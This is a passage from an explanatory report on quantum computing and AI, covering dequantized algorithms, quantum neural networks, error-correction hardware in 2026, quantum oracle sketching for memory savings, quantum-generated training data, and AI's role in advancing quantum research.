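Kerenidis (2026), in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning*, argues that the remaining advantages are sometimes large. He adds that dequantized algorithms seem to be slower in practice than the ordinary algorithms already in use, which work directly with the whole table. Quantum computers might therefore have an advantage over the methods used in practice, but he says proving it will take large, fast quantum computers and an efficient QRAM.

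Later researchers reduced the gap a lot. Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) studied systems of linear equations and several related problems in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*. If a table contains about ρ² independent patterns, a quantum computer needs about ρ lookups and the best dequantized algorithms need about ρ⁴. They proved that, in the worst case, no ordinary algorithm with the same kind of access to the data can do much better than ρ⁴. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found the main result.

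A gain this large would completely change the overhead calculation. The table shows where different gains break even, assuming a 10¹³-fold slowdown, one operation per step and 20,000 reliable operations a second.

| Quantum steps for N ordinary steps | N at break-even | Quantum steps | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of N | 10²⁶ | 10¹³ | 16 years |
| Cube root of N | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 million | Under 3 minutes |
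| Fourth root of N | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 20,000 | 1 second |

*Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from a separate estimate. Even under assumptions that favour the quantum computer, square-root gains look too small to be worthwhile, but fourth-root gains look much better.

But the fourth-root gain is a worst-case result, and it doesn't count the work of storing the data. Chakrabarti and colleagues' hardest tables consist largely of unpredictable plus and minus signs, so an ordinary computer has to read a large part of them. Nobody has shown that useful training data looks like this. If ρ is 100, such a table has around 100 million entries, and all of them must be loaded before the quantum computer can make its roughly 100 lookups. The gain is useful only if people ask many questions about the same table, but a network's parameters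 change at every step of training.

*A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (Chang and Cerezo, 2025) concludes that the true capabilities of quantum machine learning are still unknown after three decades of research. Researchers have proved some advantages, mostly for contrived tasks, but a 2026 proof of an exponential saving in memory covers more realistic ones.

### Neural networks made of qubits

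Developers could train a quantum circuit with adjustable settings instead of speeding up ordinary networks. These circuits, called quantum neural networks, process one example at a time, so they don't need to hold a whole dataset in QRAM.

Quantum circuits are difficult to train because of "barren plateaus". In a typical large circuit, changing any one setting hardly affects the result, so the training algorithm can't determine which way to adjust it. Researchers can design circuits that avoid this problem, but *Quantum Deep Learning* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary computers can often simulate these circuits, which removes the reason for using a quantum computer.

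Kerenidis proposes a circuit that he says is both trainable and hard to simulate, but training it would still take a lot of computation. With 300 qubits and a difficulty setting of 100, each training step would require running 120,000 different circuits, each repeated many times because measurements are random. The standard method would need three times as many circuits. An ordinary network can calculate the adjustments for all its parameters at once, with about twice the work of making a prediction. Kerenidis acknowledges that it is unknown whether the quantum version would learn anything more useful.

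### Hardware in late 2026

Qubits are sensitive to disturbances, so a long calculation needs error correction. This spreads the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical ones, so that the computer can find and fix errors without measuring the information itself. Adding more physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable if their error rates are low enough, and less reliable otherwise.

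Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, tested this on Helios, a computer made by their company, Quantinuum, that uses electrically charged atoms as qubits. They stored one logical qubit for 20 rounds of error correction:

| Physical qubits used | Errors per round |
|---|---|
| 13 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 37 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 73 | 1 in 200,000 |

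Each increase in size cut errors about twelvefold. The last figure is uncertain because it comes from only three failures in 29,000 tests. Gundlach and colleagues assume that useful algorithms need an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁸. If errors kept falling twelvefold with each increase, each logical qubit would need about 1,400 physical qubits to reach that rate. Helios has too few qubits to hold even two logical qubits of the largest size tested.

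Other designs use fewer physical qubits. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports storing two logical qubits in a block of 20 physical qubits on Helios, each with about one error per 20,000 rounds. These experiments mainly test memory and simple operations. Nobody has yet run a long, useful calculation with this level of protection against errors.

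Companies' counts of logical qubits are hard to compare. Infleqtion ran 30 on 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*) points out that its method detects errors but doesn't correct them. When it finds one, the computer has to discard the run and start again, which becomes impractical in long calculations.

In an IBM experiment, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*) used 64 qubits for a calculation and 12 more to detect errors. They could keep only about one run in 2,600 and discarded the rest. They estimate that current methods couldn't simulate the result on ordinary computers. But other researchers simulated an earlier version with about 159 hours of computing on H100 chips, which would cost a few hundred dollars to rent.

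IBM has one of the most detailed public plans. It intends to spend more than $10 billion on quantum computing over five years (IBM, 2026). It plans to connect two of its next-generation processors in 2027 (Ramesh, 2026, *IBM expands quantum roadmap with 520-qubit Nighthawk processor*). Its target for 2029 is Starling, a computer with about 200 logical qubits that could run 100 million operations (EconoTimes, *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*). DARPA, a US defence research agency, has selected IBM for a programme in which independent experts test whether companies can build such machines.

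Starling would be a great advance for quantum computing but wouldn't make Grover's search useful for AI. Even if every check took one operation, Starling could search only about 10¹⁶ items before reaching its limit of 100 million operations, which is ten billion times too few to break even. An H100 does 100 million ordinary operations in about 50 billionths of a second.

### What could change the forecast

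Gundlach and colleagues conclude that quantum computers will have little effect on AI training in the next decade or two without a breakthrough. They varied the assumed speeds and rates of progress, and in almost every case quantum matrix multiplication still had no advantage by 2050. Faster growth in the number of qubits made little difference because the calculations were limited by speed rather than size.

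Cheaper operations would help more, but even if the number of reliable quantum operations per dollar doubled every year and AI chips stopped improving, closing a 10¹³-fold gap would take 43 years. Other kinds of quantum hardware might close the gap faster. Computers that use light could be much quicker, but there is less evidence about how well they would work. Computers that use charged atoms make fewer errors than IBM's type, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that each operation takes about a thousand times longer.

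A new quantum algorithm could change the forecast more suddenly. It would need to provide a speedup well beyond quadratic on a compute-heavy part of training, while moving little data into or out of the quantum computer. AI has already found important results about quantum algorithms, including Chakrabarti and colleagues' main result, so it might also find such an algorithm.

If a quantum algorithm for training neural networks were discovered today, no computer could run it at a useful scale. AI training would speed up only as companies built the machines, which would probably take years. A sudden jump would be more plausible if companies had already built large quantum computers for other purposes, such as chemistry, because they could then start using the algorithm almost immediately. But if the algorithm depended on quantum random-access memory (QRAM), they would also need a much larger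 QRAM than anyone has built. Chemistry gives them little reason to build one, because its calculations use little data.

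## Quantum memory savings and quantum-made data

Most quantum algorithms for machine learning need a fast way to load ordinary data into the computer, and QRAM may never provide one at scale. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works without QRAM. The method saves memory rather than time, but it is the strongest case so far that quantum computers could help with machine learning on ordinary data.

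### Building a lookup from passing samples

Many quantum algorithms get their data through an operation called an oracle, which looks up many items in superposition. Suppose the data are 1,000 films, each labelled "liked" or "disliked". The oracle flips the sign of the amplitude of every liked film, as Grover's search does for the right item. An amplitude also has a direction, called its phase, and turning the phase by 180 degrees flips the amplitude's sign.

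The new method, quantum oracle sketching, builds this flip from many small turns. Suppose 100,000 records arrive one at a time, each giving a randomly chosen film and its label. If the label is "liked", the computer turns that film's amplitude by 1.8 degrees. It discards each record before the next one arrives. Each film comes up about 100 times, so the amplitudes of the liked films turn by about 180 degrees in total and the others don't move. Ten qubits are enough to hold an amplitude for every film, and the computer never stores the list.

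The result is approximate, because a liked film that happens to come up 90 times gets a turn of 162 degrees. Using ten times as many records, each with a tenth of the turn, cuts the error about tenfold. Each sample affects only its own item, so a lookup among N items with error ε takes about N/ε samples. With more general random operations, errors would build up so fast that one lookup would take about N² samples, which would cancel any advantage.

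Each lookup uses up its samples, so the next one needs new ones. An algorithm that makes Q lookups also needs each one to be Q times more accurate to keep the total error the same. It therefore needs about NQ²/ε samples, and Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. For a million items, 100 lookups and a total error of 10%, that is about 100 billion samples, or 100,000 per item.

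The method also works for noisy data and for large tables of numbers, so it can supply input to algorithms like HHL. If the same sample tends to arrive several times in a row, the computer needs that many times more samples. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) uses the same accumulation of small turns for data in which every item arrives a fixed number of times in random order.

HHL's other problem was reading out the answer. Zhao and colleagues added a measurement method that produces a small model, which can make predictions on an ordinary computer.

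### What they proved

The proof covers three tasks: solving systems of linear equations, sorting items into two classes with a linear rule, and dimension reduction, which finds the main directions in which data vary. For each task, the number of qubits needed grows only with a power of the logarithm of the amount of data. An ordinary computer that performs as well on every suitable dataset needs exponentially more memory.

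The argument about ordinary computers concerns what they forget. In the hardest cases, every useful fact is scattered across several batches of data, so a computer has to remember part of one batch until the next arrives. Suppose an ordinary algorithm needs C lookups to solve a problem and a quantum algorithm needs Q. If both computers see the same number of samples, the ordinary one needs memory of at least about C/Q²:

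| Ordinary lookups | Quantum lookups | Minimum ordinary memory, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (square root, as in Grover's search) | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 (fourth root) | About 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

So the proof gives no memory saving for Grover's search. For a saving, the number of lookups must fall by much more than it does with Grover's search. The paper uses a problem in which the quantum computer needs only a few lookups, however large the dataset is.

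Claims that quantum computers are faster usually assume that no fast ordinary algorithm exists for the same problem. Nobody has proved this for factoring, for example. The memory result would hold even if ordinary computers turned out to be as fast as quantum ones, provided quantum mechanics is correct.

The hardest cases are artificial, which weakens the argument for a quantum advantage. The quantum method works on any dataset that meets its conditions, but an ordinary computer might compress a particular real dataset much better than the worst case suggests. The proof of an advantage in time is also narrower, because it applies only to data whose patterns keep changing and to ordinary computers with too little memory to keep up. An ordinary computer that can store the whole dataset takes a similar number of steps, and Zhao and colleagues accept that it may finish sooner because its operations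 are faster.

### Film reviews and blood cells

They tested for a saving on four public sets of real data: film reviews, gene activity in single blood cells, online newsgroup posts and chemical compounds tested as possible drugs. The film review task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits, while the ordinary methods they tested needed ten thousand to a million times as many stored numbers to perform as well.

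The number of qubits is small because it depends on logarithms of the data's size. By the paper's formula, one prediction takes 55 logical qubits for a dataset of 50,000 reviews containing 100,000 different words, where the most common word appears in 30,000 reviews. If all three numbers were a thousand times larger, it would take 85.

The researchers ran these tests on ordinary hardware, without a quantum computer. They had proved that the quantum method reaches the exact solution with enough samples, so they calculated that solution and used its accuracy as the quantum method's. They did not simulate the quantum calculation step by step, which is beyond ordinary computers at this size.

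That shortcut worked because the datasets are small. Sixty qubits times ten thousand to a million gives 600,000 to 60 million numbers, which take up about 2 to 240 megabytes, less than a phone's memory.

The comparison was fair in some ways but incomplete. Some of the ordinary methods merged words at random to save memory. Others learned which words were important enough to keep, and were up to seven percentage points more accurate at medium memory sizes. They still needed far more memory than the quantum method to match it. But Zhao and colleagues left for later work the methods tuned to each dataset, which a company would use.

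### Objections and answers

In *Quantum Computers Could Revolutionize AI*, the blogger amithagar objected that the paper proves a form of compression for a machine that doesn't exist, and that it sets aside an "exponential runtime overhead". The current version of the paper describes the overhead as roughly proportional to the amount of data. Both descriptions are right, because each extra qubit can double the number of data items, so a running time proportional to the data is exponential in the number of qubits.

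The same overhead applies to the most striking claim about the method. In *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, an April 2026 post on the Quantum Frontiers blog, the paper's lead author wrote that 300 logical qubits could outperform an ordinary machine made from every atom in the observable universe, but that this would take a dataset and a processing time on the same scale. The lead author also wrote that the team had "validated" the advantage on real data, but in the paper's current abstract the team claims only to provide evidence for it.

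Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, examined what running the method would require. The quantum state has to survive while the whole stream of data arrives, and each sample has to control a calculation already under way, but today's quantum computers mostly run jobs prepared in advance. The lookups can be prepared in advance, but then an ordinary computer has to build and store them, and the proven memory saving no longer applies.

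Markidis simulated the prepared version, using it to match related DNA sequences. In a collection with 16,288 short fragments, 8,192 samples were enough to get 99% of the matches right. The problem was the number of operations the circuits needed. A smaller test, with nine qubits and 1,024 samples, took about a million two-qubit operations, nearly all in sequence. Combining repeated samples reduced that to about 400,000 at best.

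This suggests how slow a larger calculation might be. If each sample takes a thousand operations, the 100 billion samples in the earlier example would take 10¹⁴ operations, or about 160 years at 20,000 reliable operations a second. Better circuits would help, and Zhao and colleagues point out that many of the small turns could happen at the same time because their order doesn't matter. They haven't yet estimated the full running time.

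Current hardware is far from handling such streams. *A new quantum technique tackles one of computing's biggest obstacles* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a claimed record for storing data on an IBM quantum computer and reading it back. The record involved thousands of data points, and tests on protein sequences recovered at most 92.3% of the information correctly.

### Why the saving matters little to frontier AI

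Storage space for training data doesn't limit language models. The text DeepSeek used for V4-Pro takes up about 66 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. AI chips do run short of fast memory, but they need it for the network's parameters and the intermediate results of its calculations. Nobody has shown that oracle sketching can reduce either.

The tasks are also much simpler than training a language model. A linear rule for film reviews gives each word a weight and adds the weights, so it can't capture how "not" reverses the meaning of the next word unless somebody adds the pair as a separate feature. The lead author agrees in a post that the results don't yet imply any immediate use for large language models, and compares quantum machine learning today with ordinary machine learning before neural networks took over, when researchers relied on simple methods they could analyse.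 The comparison may be a good one, but it doesn't show when a quantum equivalent of deep learning might arrive, or whether one exists.

The memory saving is more useful when nobody can store the data. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, produces petabytes an hour, and physicists keep perhaps one event in 100,000. A quantum computer could in principle learn from the events they now throw away. But even at one petabyte an hour, it would have to process about 280 billion bytes a second, far more than any quantum computer now planned could handle.

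### Quantum computers as a source of training data

A quantum computer can also help AI by producing training data. Chemists already calculate the energies of different arrangements of atoms in a chosen set of molecules, then train a neural network to predict the results. The network can then estimate the energies of new molecules far faster than the original calculation could.

Such a network can't be much more accurate than its examples, and accurate examples are hard to compute on ordinary computers when a molecule's electrons strongly affect one another. Describing these electrons takes a huge number of amplitudes, which qubits can hold directly. The quantum computer has to supply only the examples, because the trained network runs on ordinary chips.

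In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, Spiropulu and Neven (2026) compare a quantum computer used in this way to a programmable laboratory. One of their examples is the plasma inside a fusion fuel pellet just before it ignites. Experiments on this plasma last at most picoseconds to nanoseconds, and Spiropulu and Neven estimate that one second of data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars. Another example is the shape of proteins attached to other molecules, which the usual measurements often fail to determine. A quantum computer could help interpret signals from the atomic nuclei and work out the distances between them. Researchers have so far used this approach only on small organic molecules.

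Neven leads Google's quantum laboratory and is also an author of the memory paper, so these examples come from someone with a stake in the technology. But the general idea has theoretical support. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026) cites proofs that adding quantum-made data to a training set can let ordinary models do things that ordinary computation alone can't. The quantum-made data contains the results of calculations that the ordinary computer couldn't have done, and the model can generalise from them.

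The same fact limits how much quantum hardware people will need. Caltech reported on work by Hsin-Yuan Huang and John Preskill, who also co-wrote the memory paper, showing that ordinary computers can learn to solve some difficult quantum problems from data. If a network can learn to predict the properties of a whole family of materials from a few thousand examples, researchers have little reason to run a quantum computer on every member, and they don't need one if laboratory measurements can supply the examples.

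Early machines would also produce data slowly. At 20,000 operations a second, the longest calculation IBM's planned Starling computer allows would take about 83 minutes. Running nonstop, the machine would finish about 6,300 of these a year, and some results need many repetitions. That is tiny next to the trillions of tokens in a language model's training set, but the data could be useful in chemistry if nobody could get the same numbers any other way.

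### The limits outside physics and chemistry

Quantum computers can only produce data about things they are good at calculating. They can't supply better records of how an engineer finds a fault or how a lawyer prepares a case. Tomašev and colleagues note that even in science, most proven quantum advantages concern theoretical constructions, and practical uses have been difficult to find. They write that many real problems "do not appear sufficiently quantum shaped".

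More data doesn't always help, even when a quantum computer can solve the problem. An ordinary computer can easily make factoring exercises by multiplying two prime numbers and hiding them. The obstacle is finding a pattern in the examples that leads to a fast method. Spiropulu and Neven instead say AI can't learn factoring because it would need too much training data and computing.

Quantum-made data could still produce a jump in one field. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, learned from a database that scientists had taken fifty years to build. If a quantum computer produced equally valuable data on catalysts or superconductors within a year or two, predictions in that field might improve abruptly, but a general measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index would hardly move. Better materials could eventually lead to better AI chips, but only after the usual years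 of development and manufacturing.

### How AI helps to build quantum computers

AI currently helps quantum computing more than the reverse. One important use of AI is decoding. An error-correcting quantum computer repeatedly runs checks on groups of physical qubits, and a failed check indicates an error nearby. A program called a decoder must work out the most likely error from the pattern of failed checks, and do so fast enough to keep up with the computer, or uncorrected errors pile up.

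Finding the best explanation is extremely hard in general, and errors in real devices often affect several qubits together in ways that simple decoders don't account for. A neural network can learn these patterns from the device itself. Tomašev and colleagues report that Google's AlphaQubit decoded small and medium-sized codes with nearly the best possible accuracy. AlphaQubit 2, from 2025, handles larger codes and some that had lacked good decoders, with a throughput of under a microsecond.

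Researchers also use AI to tune the laser and microwave pulses that control qubits, and to search for new error-correcting codes that need fewer physical qubits. Tomašev and colleagues think better codes could make useful quantum computers arrive sooner and run calculations orders of magnitude faster, but they call this speculative.

A thousandfold speedup would cut the 160 years in the earlier example to about two months, but it would help much less with training neural networks. If the ten-trillion-fold cost gap for Grover's search shrank a thousandfold, the search would break even at 10²⁰ items instead of 10²⁶, which is still far more than the few hundred settings developers try when tuning a network.

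AI is also advancing quantum theory, and some of its results limit what we can hope for from quantum computers. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that a startup called Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Claude model to prove a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. According to the conjecture, if a quantum algorithm needs only a few lookups to answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits, at least one bit must noticeably influence the answer. An ordinary computer can then look up that bit, find the next influential one, and repeat until the remaining bits hardly matter.

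For most strings, then, the ordinary computer needs only moderately more lookups than the quantum one. This confirms that quantum computers won't have an enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about unstructured data. The result doesn't affect factoring or chemistry, where quantum algorithms use a special structure in the problem, and it doesn't undermine the memory proof, whose hard cases contain a hidden correlation.

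Tomašev and colleagues hope for a "virtuous cycle" in which AI and quantum computers improve each other. The weaker of these two effects would limit the cycle's speed. AI may bring a large quantum computer years sooner, but that would speed up AI research only if the computer then helped to train models, design chips or produce data that AI developers badly need.

### The error-correction threshold

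Quantum computers themselves could become useful quite suddenly. Once physical error rates fall below the threshold at which error correction starts to help, its benefit grows very fast. For the surface code, the most widely studied design, a common rule of thumb for the error rate of a logical qubit is

P = 0.1 × (p/p₀)^((d + 1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate and p₀ is the threshold, which is about 1%. The distance d measures the size of the code, which uses about 2d² physical qubits. For distances of 5 and 25, the rule gives:

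| Physical error rate, as a share of the threshold | Logical error rate with about 50 qubits | Logical error rate with about 1,250 qubits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 1 in 80,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 12 billion |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 trillion |

Reducing physical errors fivefold, from half the threshold to a tenth of it, makes the larger logical qubit about a billion times more reliable. The effect is sharper in long calculations. A calculation of 100 million operations finishes without an error about once in 22,000 attempts if there is one error per 10 million operations, but 90% of the time if there is one per billion. Yudkowsky had this kind of threshold in mind when he compared AI to a nuclear reactor.

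Yet crossing the threshold has not made quantum computers suddenly useful. Google showed with its Willow chip in December 2024 that a larger code could make a logical qubit more reliable, and Quantinuum has since improved reliability by a wider margin with Helios. Both machines were too small for long calculations, so engineers still have to build many more qubits, which they do one generation of hardware at a time.

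Better software could produce a more sudden jump, because a company can install it on a machine it already has. A computer with 10,000 physical qubits holds seven logical qubits if its error-correcting code uses 1,400 physical qubits for each. If AI found an equally reliable code that needed a tenth as many, and the hardware could run it, the same computer would hold 71. Judging by qubit count alone, that would be enough for the film-review task.

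Such a step would do very little for general AI capability. More reliable qubits wouldn't close the cost gap in training, which comes mostly from how few operations a quantum computer can do at once. They would make oracle sketching possible, but for linear models on data that ordinary computers can already store. They could quickly improve AI models of molecules, but collecting examples for those models would take time, and it would take more time for the models to affect anything outside the laboratory.

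The clearest exception is a problem that a quantum computer solves directly. Factoring the 2,048-bit numbers used in encryption would take a supercomputer trillions of years and a large quantum computer hours, according to Spiropulu and Neven. The quantum computer would need about a thousand logical qubits, according to the lead author's post. An AI agent that could rent such a machine would gain the ability to break that encryption on the day the machine opened to customers, as would any person with an account.
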